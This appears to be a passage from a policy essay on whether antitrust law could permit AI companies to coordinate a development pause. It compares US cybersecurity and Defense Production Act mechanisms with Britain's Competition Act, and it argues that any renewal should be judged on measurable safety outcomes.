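A legislature that is unsure whether a pause works could permit one for a limited time. The Schiff–Banks bill has no expiry date, but the cybersecurity law on which its sponsors modelled it does. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*, reported in November that the law's protections were running on a temporary extension due to end in December, and that 35 industry groups wanted Congress to renew them. An expiry date like that does not test the evidence, since a protection that works well can still lapse because Congress is busy.

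The Defense Production Act of 1950 has a better mechanism, which lets the government sponsor agreements among rivals to deal with threats to national defence. The Act defines these to include threats to critical infrastructure. The Attorney General must first find in writing that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. The agreement ends after five years unless officials make their findings again. Companies that follow it have a defence in court, but they must prove that they qualify. The government used this procedure in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment. For an AI pause, the Attorney General would decide whether a milder measure would work, and the companies would need sponsorship from an administration that has accused them of trying to shield themselves from competition.

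Britain can act faster because its Competition Act lets a minister exclude agreements from the prohibition for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". In March 2020 the government did so for supermarkets that needed to coordinate deliveries. Nobody had to prove the emergency, since shoppers could see the empty shelves. A minister who excluded an agreement to pause AI development would have to rely on evidence that most of the public could not check.

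A five-year exemption is too long for AI, and six months might be more suitable. But the companies should not be able to renew it just because no catastrophe has happened. Suppose the risk of catastrophe over six months is 0.5% without a pause and 0.4% with one. The chance of six months with no catastrophe is then 99.5% without the pause and 99.6% with it, so getting through them safely is almost no evidence that the pause worked. The companies would have to show something they can measure in that time, such as how many dangerous faults they repaired, how many failed tests were false alarms, and how far developers outside the agreement had advanced.
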